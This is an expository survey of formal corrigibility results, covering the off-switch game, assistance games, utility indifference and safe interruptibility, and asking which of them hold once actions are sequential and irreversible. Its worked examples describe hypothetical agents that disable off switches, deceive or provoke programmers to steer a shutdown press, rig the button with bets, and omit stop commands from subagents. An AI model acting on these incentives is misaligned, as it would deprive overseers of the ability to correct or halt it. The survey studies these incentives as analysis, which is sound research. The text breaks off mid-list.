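# Which formal alignment results survive when actions have irreversible, lasting consequences

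## One-shot games, sequences and irreversible acts

AI alignment is the study of how to build artificial agents that do what people want and stay open to correction when they do not. Some researchers write down a small mathematical model of an agent, a human and a payoff, then prove that an agent of a certain design will behave safely in it, for example by accepting shutdown or asking before doing something drastic. The best-known result concerns the off-switch game, in which an agent may act, switch itself off, or wait for a human who may switch it off. According to the summary in *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), the agent accepts shutdown if it is optimising for the human's utility but is uncertain what that utility is. Other theorems cover agents that rank safety above their task, are penalised for closing off options, or consult a trusted mentor.

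Many of these proofs cover a single decision, or a series of decisions that have no lasting effect on the world. When agents delete files, move money or run laboratory equipment, each action changes the situation in which they take the next one, and some actions permanently remove options. Safety results from the simpler models do not automatically hold for these agents. One has to check each theorem separately, using a few tools from decision theory and economics.

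### Decision processes and value

The standard model of acting over time is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has five parts:

- a set of states, the situations the world can be in;
- a set of acts;
- transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a), the chance that act a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward r(s, a), a number for how good the step was;
- a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the worth of each later step.

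"Markov" means that the present state contains everything about the past that bears on the future. A policy is a rule for choosing an act in each state. The return is the discounted sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, and the value of a state, V(s), is the return the agent can expect from there under its policy. The value of an act in a state splits into two terms:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)]

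An act's value in a sequence combines its immediate payoff with its continuation value, which is the expected worth of everything that can still happen after the present step. Most of the trouble with irreversible acts comes from their effect on the continuation value.

Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives two interpretations of the discount factor γ. It can express a preference for early rewards. For example, at γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. It can also express a chance of 1 − γ that the interaction ends at the next step. At γ = 0 the agent is myopic, meaning that only the immediate reward counts. A permanent loss of 1 unit per step, starting now, gives a total discounted loss of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99, 10 at γ = 0.9 and 1 at γ = 0. A safety proof that requires a very small γ is therefore close to a one-shot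 proof, however many steps its model contains.

The agent often cannot see the state. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), it receives only observations, which may be noisy or incomplete. It keeps a belief state, which assigns a probability to each state it might be in, and updates it by Bayes' rule as observations arrive. Finding the best policy for a POMDP is computationally intractable in general, but alignment theorists use POMDPs anyway because the hidden part of the state can include what the human wants.

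### Three settings

In the one-shot setting, the agent makes a single decision and can't act or learn anything afterward. For example, it must either send a drafted letter or discard it. The continuation value is zero, so Q(s, a) is the reward.

In the stateless repeated setting, there are many rounds, and nothing done in one round changes the situation in the next. Reinforcement learning researchers call such problems bandits, after the slot machine. One of Murphy's examples is a system that picks an advertisement for each visitor to a web page. The system learns which advertisements people click on, but its choice for one visitor doesn't affect the next. Its actions can therefore differ in what they teach it, but not in how they change the world. This simplification is easier to notice in clinical trials, another standard application, where the model treats a fatal dose as one very low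 reward with no effect on later rounds.

In the sequential setting, each act changes the state that later acts start from. If an agent manages a reservoir, water it releases today is unavailable tomorrow, so the value of a release depends on the season ahead. But rain will refill the reservoir, so a problem can be sequential without containing any irreversible acts. An act is irreversible if the agent can no longer reach some state that it could have reached before, as would happen if it demolished the dam.

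*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) observes that nearly all learning theory assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that an agent can recover from any error. Some proofs require that every state be reachable from every other, and some periodically reset the agent to its starting point. Under these assumptions, an agent can try everything, because good performance later will make up for any early mistake. A self-driving car cannot make up for a crash this way, because the crash is a trap, a state from which good outcomes are unreachable.

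Whether an act counts as irreversible depends on which differences the modeller chose to represent. As Murphy points out in a footnote, a modeller can make almost any process Markov by including its whole history in the state. No state then ever recurs, so every act is irreversible, even a trivial one. The importance of an irreversible act for safety depends on how much value the lost states held, and to whom.

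### Where irreversibility enters

Irreversibility can enter a model of an agent and its overseer in four places. A theorem that holds when it enters in one place may fail when it enters in another.

Irreversibility most obviously arises in the task itself, as when an agent deletes the only copy of a file or administers a drug. An agent doesn't need a robot body to do something irreversible. *Metis AI* (Li, 2026) gives the examples of a judge publishing a sentence and a trader executing a position, which require only keystrokes but have lasting consequences that spread through institutions.

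Shutdown can also be irreversible. Modellers usually represent it as an absorbing state, one that leads only to itself and pays nothing, so an agent that enters it gives up its entire continuation value. In a one-shot model there is no continuation value to give up, and shutdown looks cheap for that reason alone. (If the operators can restart the agent, the loss shrinks to the length of the interruption.)

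Waiting can also have irreversible consequences, but these are harder to spot because waiting looks like doing nothing. The simplest off-switch game assumes that nothing changes while the human decides. In practice, a chemical leak may continue or an offer may expire in that time, so an agent that asks for permission and receives it too late has let something irreversible happen.

Finally, an act can destroy the means of correction, such as the off switch, the logs that an overseer reads, or the overseer's authority to intervene. In the one-round game in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), one of the agent's three moves is to disable the off switch and act. The paper penalises any first-round move that permanently removes later options. The current task may still go well after such a move, so its payoff need not reflect the loss. The harm comes at the next mistake,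 when nobody can step in. A model that ends after one decision leaves out that later mistake, so it cannot account for the loss unless it includes an explicit penalty.

### What free information is worth

An agent defers when it proposes an act and leaves the human to allow or stop it. The human's answer gives the agent information, and under a theorem of decision theory that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967, free information never lowers expected utility. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces earlier versions to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the logician Janina Hosiasson, and Leonard Savage's 1954 textbook.

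The proof is short. Let f(j, k) be the payoff of act j when the observation gives result k, weighted by probability. An agent that looks first can choose the best act for each result. An agent that does not look has to choose one act for all results together. The theorem is then the inequality

Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

which holds because the informed agent could always ignore the result and pick the same act every time. The two sides are equal only when a single act is best whatever the result.

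*Don't Look Now*, by Ahmed and Salow, uses a bet as an illustration, and adding numbers to it shows how much free information can be worth. Suppose you can stake $1 at even odds on a horse with a 50% chance of winning, so betting and not betting are both worth zero in expectation. A tipster offers you a free forecast. He predicts a win half the time, and the horse wins 80% of the races in which he predicts a win and 20% of the others. If you listen, you bet only when the forecast is favourable, and that bet is worth 60 cents on average. Since the forecast is favourable half the time, listening is worth 30 cents in expectation, although the forecast may be wrong in any given race.

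The result holds only if the information costs nothing, and Ahmed and Salow count time and lost opportunity as costs along with money. Gathering the information may change the agent's beliefs, but it must not change the facts on which success depends or the acts still available. Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* illustrates a violation of this second condition with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until the crucial moment. Asked whether he is sure that it is dry, he replies that he lit it a little while ago to make sure. The test was accurate, but it irreversibly used up the match.

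Skyrms adds the condition that the agent must be certain that it will revise its beliefs properly and then choose the best act in light of them. Ahmed and Salow raise a related problem. Suppose you glance at an unmarked clock whose hand can take 60 positions, and your eyesight is good to within one position either way. If the hand is at 53, you learn only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so you would pay 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 on "even", and lose. If the hand is at an even number, you would bet on "odd" and also lose. You can foresee this, so you should refuse to look. Ahmed and Salow accept that it is contested whether perception works like this. But the example shows that "more information is better" depends on assumptions about how the agent takes in the information, as well as on the information being free.

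### Keeping an option open

Good's theorem compares making a decision with and without first looking at the evidence. Economists asked a related question about how information that will arrive later anyway should affect what one does now. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in the same year, answered it for irreversible investments. A reversible choice is worth more if the decision-maker will learn something before the next choice, and this added value is called quasi-option value.

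Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the model in its simplest form. A planner can preserve or develop a tract of land in each of two periods. Development is permanent. The benefits in the second period are uncertain now, and the planner will know them when that period begins. If the land is still untouched by then, the planner can take whichever course has turned out better. Quasi-option value is the difference between choosing after the news and choosing before it:

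E[max(preserve, develop)] − max(E[preserve], E[develop])

It is never negative, for the same mathematical reason as in Good's theorem, and it does not depend on any dislike of risk.

An example with invented numbers shows how quasi-option value can change a decision. Developing land in the first period brings in 2. In the second period, developed land is worth either +8 or −6, with equal chances, and preserved land is worth 0. Developing now is therefore worth 3 in expectation, 2 from the first period and 1 from the second. A planner who expects to learn nothing before the second period values preservation at 1, the expected worth of developing later, and so develops now. A planner who expects to learn the truth by then would develop later only in the good case, so preservation is worth half of 8, or 4, and this planner waits. The quasi-option value is 3, the difference between the two planners'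 valuations of preservation. It raises the value of waiting but doesn't always justify it. If first-period development brought in 5, both planners would develop now.

Li concludes that expected-value optimisation makes AI commit too early, because it treats the decision as a one-shot calculation. That is true of an agent given a one-shot model, but not of expected-value maximisation in general. In the formula for Q(s, a) above, the value of the next state already includes the value of the best choice the agent can make there with what it knows by then. An agent that computes continuation values correctly has therefore already counted the quasi-option value, and adding a separate bonus for it would count it twice.

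Arrow and Fisher's result depends on what Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls independent learning, the assumption that information about the consequences of development arrives over time whether or not anyone develops. If the only way to find out what an act does is to do it, waiting provides no information and so has no extra value.

Their proof also covers only all-or-nothing choices or linear benefits. For graded choices with nonlinear benefits, Larry Epstein showed in 1980 that the prospect of learning can favour the less flexible choice. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) illustrates this with a saver who will find out next year what return their savings can earn. Saving more now is the flexible choice, because money already spent is gone. Yet a saver who strongly prefers even consumption from year to year (an elasticity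 of intertemporal substitution below 1) saves less when they expect to learn. The information will make their later years better on average, so they spend more now to share in that gain. Good's theorem still holds, because the information still helps the saver, but expecting to know more later is not always a reason to keep more options open now.

Researchers disagree about how often the exceptions matter. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) describe the conditions under which scientific uncertainty justifies immediate caution as quite restrictive but plausible, whereas Narain and colleagues consider the exceptions special and probably unimportant in practice. The original all-or-nothing result applies when an agent chooses between acting and waiting, but Epstein's exception can arise when the agent chooses how much of something to use up.

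### The archive example and the three verdicts

Most of the comparisons between theorems can use one small example. An agent can permanently delete an archive of old files, shut itself down, or propose the deletion and wait for the human to allow or stop it. With probability 0.6 the archive is clutter, and deleting it is worth +10 to the human. With probability 0.4 it contains something irreplaceable, and deleting it is worth −20. Shutdown is worth 0.

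In the simplest version, the human knows which case is true and answers at once, the probabilities are right, and nothing happens afterwards. Any of these assumptions can fail while the others hold. Shutdown may end years of useful work by the agent. The disk may fill up while the agent waits for an answer. The human may see only a list of file names and misjudge what the files contain, or the figure of 0.6 may be wrong. The archive may also hold the records someone would need to discover later that deleting it was a mistake.

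A theorem proved for the one-shot or stateless repeated setting can have one of three outcomes when actions happen in sequence and some are irreversible. It *holds unchanged* if its original premises still imply its conclusion when payoffs include continuation values. It *holds on a stronger assumption* if the conclusion follows only with a further premise, such as that waiting does not reduce payoffs or that the human can foresee lasting effects. A premise counts as further even if it was implicit in the one-shot model because that model has no later steps in which the premise could be false. The theorem *fails* if some case satisfies all its premises but violates its conclusion, and the conclusion can be restored only by assuming it.

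Good's theorem holds unchanged by this test. Its payoffs can be whole continuation values, and it explicitly assumes that information is free and that gathering it leaves the agent's options as they were. Those conditions are much harder to meet when the world changes while the agent gathers information.

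## Deference from uncertainty about human wishes

An agent with a fixed objective has a reason to avoid shutdown because, in Stuart Russell's phrase, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". This applies to almost any objective and doesn't depend on a survival instinct. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proposed to remove this reason by designing an agent that tries to maximise value for the human but is uncertain what the human values. If the human reaches for the switch, the agent treats this as evidence that its plan was bad for the human, and so no longer has a reason to carry it out. The agent would still have a reason to guard against being turned off by lightning, because a lightning strike is not evidence about whether its plan is good.

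### The off-switch theorem

The game concerns a single act, whose worth to the human is U. The human knows U but cannot write it down for the agent, which has only a probability distribution over it. The agent moves first and has three options:

- act at once, bypassing the human, which pays U;
- switch itself off, which pays 0;
- propose the act and wait, after which the human either allows it, which pays U, or switches the agent off, which pays 0.

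Both players receive the same payoff, so they differ only in what they know. Suppose the human is rational, in the sense of allowing the act whenever U is at least 0 and stopping it otherwise. Write E[U; U > 0] for the expected value of U with every case in which it is not positive counted as 0. Waiting is worth exactly this amount, because the human lets the good acts through and stops the rest. Acting at once is worth the same amount minus E[−U; U < 0], the expected harm from the bad cases. The incentive to wait, Δ, is the lead of waiting over the better of the two alternatives:

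Δ = min( E[U; U > 0], E[−U; U < 0] )

The first term is the advantage of waiting over shutdown, which comes from good acts that would otherwise not happen. The second is the advantage of waiting over acting at once, which comes from the harm the human prevents. Neither can be negative, so waiting is never worse than the alternatives. If the agent thinks the act could be either good or bad, both terms are positive and waiting is strictly best, which is Theorem 1 of the paper.

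In the archive example, deleting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, shutdown is worth 0, and waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. An agent that had to decide alone would shut down and forgo the benefit of clearing out a useless archive, while one that can ask gets that benefit without the risk.

The paper notes that its reasoning parallels Good's theorem on free information. The reasoning applies even when the agent is only slightly unsure. An agent that is 99% sure the archive is clutter values deletion at 9.7 and waiting at 9.9, so it still asks. But its incentive to ask has shrunk from 6 to 0.2, and at complete certainty it would be indifferent between asking and deleting.

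The agent has an incentive to defer only because the human's choice depends on U. If the human allowed the act with some fixed probability p regardless of U, waiting would be worth p · E[U], which can't exceed the larger of E[U] and 0. An agent that models its overseer this way therefore gains nothing from the off switch.

### Humans who make mistakes

A perfectly rational overseer is a strong assumption, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show it clearly failing when a self-driving car takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows quite well what it should do, and the toddler has little idea when pressing a big red button would help, so the car shouldn't offer one. More generally, they prove that an agent that is certain of U will wait only for a human who never errs.

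Suppose the human in the archive example gives the wrong answer with probability e, whichever case is true. Waiting is then worth 6(1 − e) − 8e, or 6 − 14e. This beats shutdown only if e is below 3/7, about 43%. If G and L stand for the two terms in Theorem 1, the expected gain from good acts and the expected harm from bad ones, the general condition is

e < min(G, L) / (G + L)

The right-hand side is never above one half, and it falls as the agent becomes more confident. An agent that is 95% sure the archive is clutter will ask only if the human errs less than about 10% of the time. At an error rate of 20%, the original agent would wait, but this one would delete the archive without asking.

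The two kinds of mistake have different effects. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, separate them by describing the whole situation with five numbers: the probability that the act is good, its average worth if good, its average worth if bad, and the human's chance of answering correctly in each case. Waiting is then worth

P(good) · P(allow | good) · E[U | good] + P(bad) · P(allow | bad) · E[U | bad]

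(The second term of their printed theorem uses the chance of a correct refusal, but it should use the chance of a missed refusal, as their proof does.) In the archive example, an over-cautious human who sometimes blocks harmless deletions makes waiting less valuable but never worse than shutdown. If the human's only mistake is letting through a share m of the harmful deletions, the value of waiting falls to 6 − 8m, so shutdown is better once m exceeds 75%.

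This solution holds only if the chance of a human mistake depends on whether the act is good or bad and not on how good or bad it is, though Wängberg and colleagues present it as complete for any pattern of human error. Suppose the 40% chance of harm in the archive example consists of a 30% chance of losing 5 and a 10% chance of losing 65. The average harm is still 20. If the human catches every small loss and misses every large one, they miss a quarter of the harmful cases, and the formula gives waiting a value of 6 − 2 = 4. Its true value is 6 − 6.5 = −0.5, so the agent would do better to shut down. Irreversible harms can easily fit this pattern, since the damage may be large and hard to see when the human approves the act.

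The 2016 paper assumes the opposite pattern. Its imperfect human allows the act with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where β measures how noisy their judgement is. This human errs mostly when little is at stake. At β = 5 they block the harmless deletion about 12% of the time but allow the harmful one only 2% of the time, and waiting is still worth 5.1. At β = 20 the two rates are 38% and 27%, and waiting is worth 1.6. Only when β exceeds about 55 does shutdown become the better choice.

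For an agent whose belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the paper derives the incentive exactly:

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here π′ is the slope of π, and C is the event that the human overrules what the agent would have done alone. The first term is the gain from the human's judgement, which is large when the agent is very uncertain and the human is noticeably more willing to allow better acts. The second term is the loss the agent would expect if the overruling were random. The proof uses an identity for normal distributions, E[U·f(U)] = μ·E[f(U)] + σ²·E[f′(U)]. Setting f = π gives the value of waiting, and subtracting the larger of μ and 0 gives Δ.

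A designer can strengthen an agent's incentive to defer by making it more uncertain than the evidence warrants, but this makes the agent less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a version of the game where the agent first receives a noisy signal of the human's preferences. The agent produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. The loss from extra uncertainty grew with the number of acts the agent had to choose among, because an agent that knows little about the human's wishes doesn't know which act to propose.

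Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, criticise the 2017 model for treating a fallible human as someone who sometimes minimises their own utility, and for leaving out the agent's learning. In their version, the human first sends the agent their choices between pairs of options, such as risotto recipes with different amounts of butter. The agent fits a probabilistic model to these choices, then implements a new option, keeps the status quo, or defers. If the human is rational, deferring is always optimal for an uncertain agent, while an agent that is certain does equally well by deferring or taking the best alternative. If the human is fallible, an agent that is certain never defers, and an uncertain agent defers only when the value of the human's judgement outweighs the expected mistakes.

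They also ran 1,000 simulations in which the agent learned from 30 noisy choices. Agents that kept a full probability distribution sometimes deferred, but those that kept only a single best estimate, as an ordinary neural network does, never did. Finally, Benavoli and colleagues added a penalty for communication. With any such penalty, an agent that is certain of the human's preferences stops deferring even to a perfectly rational human. In Theorem 1's terms, the agent waits only if Δ is larger than the penalty for asking.

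These results all belong to the one-shot setting, although the human may send information beforehand.

### Assistance games and keeping options open

The off-switch game is a small special case of the assistance game, also known as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which is defined over a sequence of steps. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) define an assistance game as a Markov decision process with two players, a human and an assistant, and a parameter θ that encodes what the human wants. In a programming task, for example, θ could be the set of tests the program must pass. The starting state and θ are drawn jointly from a known distribution. At each step both players act, the state changes, and both receive the same reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state s, their actions a_H and a_R, and θ. The human knows θ, but the assistant sees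 only the states and actions so far. A solution is a pair of policies that maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards.

Because the two players share a reward, both gain when the human makes their wishes clear and the assistant learns them. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) notes that teaching and learning emerge here from optimal play, whereas other algorithms need teaching as an explicit objective. In one experiment it cites, neural networks trained on an assistance game learned to share information, seek it and answer questions.

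Rohin Shah and colleagues, in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), showed that finding the best assistant for a given human policy amounts to solving a POMDP in which θ is part of the hidden state. They compared this with the more common approach of learning a reward function from human feedback and then optimising it. An agent that does this stops learning when it starts acting, so it can't plan around future feedback as an assistant that solves the POMDP does. In one of their examples, a robot has to bake a pie without knowing which filling the human, who is busy elsewhere, wants. Every pie needs dough, so the robot makes the dough and leaves the filling until it learns more. It does this without being programmed to keep its options open, because a finished apple pie can't become a cherry pie and the value of the half-made pie includes being able to choose the right filling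 later.

This is quasi-option value again, and the same calculation can favour closing options. Suppose the assistant is 90% sure that the archive is clutter, and the human will be back tomorrow to answer. Deleting it today is worth 9 − 2 = 7. Waiting for the answer is worth 9γ, where γ is the discount for one day, so the assistant waits only if γ is above 7/9, about 0.78. It would also delete the archive today if it expected the human never to answer, or if the files did not matter under any θ it considered possible. An optimal assistant therefore protects an option only to the extent that its model assigns value to the option and predicts informative feedback. For an agent with a good model, this is an advantage over a fixed rule against irreversible acts, because the agent will still act when waiting would lose more than the feedback is worth.

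Solving such games exactly is usually intractable, so for years researchers worked with tiny examples. Laidlaw and colleagues built a much larger one in a version of the video game Minecraft, where the assistant helps build a house without seeing the plan, which is one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities. Their assistant combines a neural network that predicts the human's actions and the rewards with a search over future moves. With a simulated human, it raised the share of the house completed from about 71% to 80% and reduced the human's building actions from 200 to 158. It also learned from corrections. In one case it had built the walls too high, and when the human broke one block, it inferred the right height and removed the other excess blocks.

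This is good evidence that planning under uncertainty about a goal can work over many steps, but it doesn't test irreversible acts, because players can remove misplaced blocks. A misplaced block loses the assistant one point and removing it earns the point back, so the assistant loses little more than time by guessing wrong and waiting for a correction.

### Two theorems from 2026

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) prove new results about sequential assistance games, asking when the human can communicate their goal completely with a single act. In their example, a human and a robot are building one of two shapes. They have two blocks left, and the human places the first. Shape A needs both blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. A robot that assumes the human is simply working towards the goal expects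 the first block to go at the side with certainty under A and with 50% probability under B. If the robot initially gave A a probability of b, it gives A a probability of 2b/(1 + b) after seeing the human place a block at the side.

When b is below 1/3, this is still less than one half, so the robot puts the last block on top and completes shape B. It also completes B if the human puts their block on top. A human who wants A therefore cannot stop a robot that starts out more than two-thirds sure of B from building B. The robot avoids this problem if it assumes the human chooses actions partly for what they communicate. A human who wanted B would do better to put the block on top, since that rules out A. A block at the side therefore signals A, and the robot responds correctly from any starting belief that doesn't exclude A.

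Their Theorem 1 generalises the example. If each goal has an act that distinguishes it from the others, and the human loses nothing by choosing that act, the two players do as well as if the robot had known the goal from the start. The proof takes the limit in which both players are perfectly rational, and assumes that both know the prior over goals. It does not restrict the effects of the robot's acts. Since the human moves first, the robot is no longer uncertain when it acts, so irreversible acts are no more dangerous than they would be for a fully informed robot. The theorem does not cover a robot that must act before it receives a clear signal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call their robot corrigible because the human can steer it to any goal, which is a different property from accepting shutdown.

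*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies the stateless repeated setting. In each of T rounds, the human sees a new preference and acts, the assistant sees the act and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. Neither player knows at the start how the other will behave, so they have to develop a common code through play. The paper measures success by regret, the gap between the players' total reward and that of a reference policy, here the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight. It gives efficient algorithms that earn at least a fraction 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best pair's total, minus a term of order T^(3/4). If the players agree on a codebook beforehand, that term shrinks to about √T. Under a standard conjecture of complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction.

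This is a strong result about learning to cooperate, but it gives little protection against irreversible mistakes. Over 10,000 rounds, T^(3/4) is 1,000, so the bound allows the players to lose the equivalent of many whole rounds while they learn. That is acceptable only if a bad round doesn't affect the next one. The proof also requires the sequence of preferences to be fixed before play starts. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove fundamental limits on what the players can learn if preferences may react to earlier rounds. They leave long interactions under a single lasting preference as an open problem.

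### The theorem in long-run values

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the sequential version of the off-switch game to future work, and the two 2026 theorems don't supply it, because neither concerns a human with an off switch. The original argument does extend to sequences with one substitution, although none of these authors makes it. Let D be the long-run value to the human of letting the agent act, minus the long-run value of shutting it down:

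D = Q(s, a) − V(off)

Here V(off) includes everything that happens without the agent. Suppose that the human allows the act exactly when D is at least 0, and that waiting is free in the sense of Good's theorem. Shutdown is worth E[V(off)], acting at once is worth E[V(off)] + E[D], and waiting is worth E[V(off)] + E[D; D > 0]. The incentive to wait is therefore

Δ = min( E[D; D > 0], E[−D; D < 0] )

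which is Theorem 1 with D in place of U.

Under the same two conditions, the agent gains nothing by disabling the switch now so that it can act freely for many steps. Any plan that bypasses the human has a version in which the agent proposes each act and waits. The human then either allows every step, which gives the same result as the original plan, or stops the agent at some point because stopping has the higher long-run value. The version with proposals is therefore at least as good, however long the plan is and however many of its acts are irreversible.

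The theorem holds in the sequential setting, but it needs a stronger assumption. The archive example shows how much that assumption matters. Suppose the agent's future work is worth 15 to the human and shutdown would end it. Allowing the deletion is then worth 25 more than shutdown if the archive is clutter and 5 less if it is not. The agent's incentive to wait falls from 6 to 2, and the highest rate of human error at which it still waits falls from 43% to 12%.

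Suppose the future work is worth 25. D is then 35 in the good case and 5 in the bad one, so the human should let the agent continue in both. But a human who considers only the deletion will see a loss of 20 in the bad case and switch the agent off. Waiting for this human is worth 0.6 × 35 = 21, while acting at once is worth 23, so the agent deletes the archive without asking. The conflict disappears if the human can refuse the deletion without ending the agent's work. The future work then happens whichever answer the human gives, so it cancels out of the comparison and the incentive returns to 6. This is a good reason to give overseers a veto over single acts, though they still need the off switch for when the fault lies in the agent itself. A counterexample with 100 rounds shows that the incentive to accept shutdown can fail in a long game.

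### Assumptions that become heavier

In the one-shot game, the human needs to know only whether one act is good. In the sequential version, they have to compare two futures, so they need some idea of what the agent will do later and what others would do without it. They also have to know what they want before the consequences arrive. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) studies people who are still learning which options they like, in a stateless repeated setting. Assistance helped most of the simulated learners, but an assistant that assumed they already knew their preferences and only sometimes made mistakes could leave them worse off than no assistant. A person who has never experienced the result of an irreversible act is in a similar position, except that they can't learn from a second attempt.

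The assumption that waiting has no downside is also less plausible over many steps. If an agent asks before each of a thousand routine acts, every question at least delays it, though few of the answers will change what it does. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* notes that earlier analyses of assistance games assumed that both players see the whole state of the world. If each has private information, or if feedback is burdensome, the agent may have a reason not to defer.

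The agent's incentive to defer depends entirely on its uncertainty, which also changes over time. In the 2016 game, the human's decision is the agent's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if other sources were available, an agent might disable its switch, learn from them and then decide for itself. Even an agent that leaves the switch alone becomes more confident as evidence accumulates, so it has less incentive to ask the human. It also has less need to ask if its prior was right, but if the prior excluded the truth, the agent may become confident of something false and stop deferring when correction matters most. This problem is known as fully updated deference.

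## Acceptance of shutdown built into preferences

Deference that rests on uncertainty can fade, so some researchers look for agents that accept shutdown whatever they believe about human wishes. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) formulated this problem in the way most later work does. They use a deliberately simple example to show why uncertainty is not enough. Programmers build an agent to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans, and expect to correct it by telling it when they are dissatisfied. The agent would have a reason to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and it would resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them. The programmers' mistake is in the rule that determines what the agent learns, so learning more under that rule doesn't fix it.

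They also reject adding penalties for deceiving people or blocking the switch, because the agent would still gain by finding a method that the penalties don't cover. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. They want an agent that has no incentive to resist shutdown.

### The button model

Soares and colleagues ask for a utility function that meets five conditions:

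- the agent shuts down when someone presses the shutdown button;
- it has no incentive to prevent the press;
- it has no incentive to press the button itself or cause others to press it;
- it has an incentive to build subagents and successors only if they also obey shutdown commands;
- otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

In the model, the agent acts, the programmers either press the shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent then takes a final action. The model uses two utility functions: U_N, the programmers' first attempt at stating what they want, which may be wrong, and U_S, which rewards shutdown. The obvious way to combine them is to score the agent by U_S if the programmers press the button and by U_N if they don't, but it is hard to decide how much utility U_S should assign to shutdown.

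Suppose the normal task is worth 10 and the programmers press the button half the time. By giving up 1 unit of the task's value, the agent can deceive them so that they press it only 10% of the time, or provoke them so that they press it 90% of the time. Its expected utility is then:

| Payoff for shutdown | Do neither | Deceive | Provoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
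| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

If the agent assigns too little utility to shutdown, it deceives the programmers, and if it assigns too much, it provokes them into shutting it down. Provocation may be more dangerous, since an agent that can't reach its own button might do harm to get someone else to press it. A utility of 10 works here, but no fixed value keeps working. If the agent wins a lottery and its task becomes worth 1,000, it again has a strong reason to avoid shutdown.

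### Utility indifference

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had already described a way to make the payoff adjust itself. Armstrong imagined someone sitting with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. A capable AI would simply try to take control of the detonator or the person, so Armstrong proposed making it indifferent instead. In the button model, the designer adds a correction to U_S that depends on the agent's first act, a₁:

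f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁]

Suppose U_S assigns a value of 1 to shutdown. If the agent leaves the programmers alone, its task is worth 10, so the correction is 9 and the agent receives 10 whether or not they press the button. If it deceives them, its task is worth 9, the correction is 8, and it receives 9 either way. The chance of a press no longer matters, so deceiving or provoking the programmers only loses the agent 1 unit. After a press, the final act can't change the correction, so the agent shuts down because that has the highest value under U_S. In a longer interaction, the correction needs a separate value for every possible history up to the press, but the argument is the same.

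This secures the first three conditions only in part, because the agent can gain by tying the button to the outcome of a bet. Before a press, the agent behaves exactly like a U_N-maximiser that is certain nobody will press the button. Soares and colleagues give the example of a coin toss that is worth 10 to the agent on heads and nothing on tails, so watching it is worth 5 on average. But the agent could build a small arm that presses the button on tails. The button would then stay unpressed only on heads, which is worth 10, and the correction gives the agent the same value when the arm presses the button. The agent therefore prefers to build the arm. It would also remove a device that pressed the button on heads. An agent that can't reach its button could get the same effect by committing to do something destructive whenever it is unlucky, so that people shut it down.

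The fourth condition fails completely. Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site, and making the machines stop on command would lower its task utility by 0.01. If they don't stop, U_S falls by 1,000, but the correction rises by 1,000 to compensate. The agent therefore leaves out the stop command to avoid losing the 0.01. For the same reason, it would not give up any task utility to repair its own switch or to make a successor obey one. Soares and colleagues thought that a different treatment of counterfactuals might remove the bets on the button. They considered the neglect of shutdown behaviour harder to fix because it comes from the compensation itself.

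Utility indifference does not stop an agent from taking irreversible actions before the shutdown button is pressed. In the archive example, suppose the programmers forgot that files can be irreplaceable, so U_N gives +10 for deletion in every case. The agent deletes the archive immediately, then accepts shutdown when someone notices and presses the button.

Indifference can even make such losses more likely. Suppose the agent has to reformat the disk that holds the archive. It can hold the files in memory during the reformat, or spend ten minutes making a backup first. With the quicker method, a shutdown partway through would destroy the archive. An agent that plans as if no shutdown will come skips the backup, however heavily U_S penalises the loss.

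### Safe interruptibility

Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) concerns agents that learn by trial and error while people occasionally override them. The danger is that the agent learns to avoid the people. Whether it does depends on the learning algorithm, as two standard ones show. Both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run value of each act, and after every step they move it towards a target made up of the reward r and the discounted value of the next state s′:

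- Q-learning uses r + γ · maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′), the value of the best act available in the next state;
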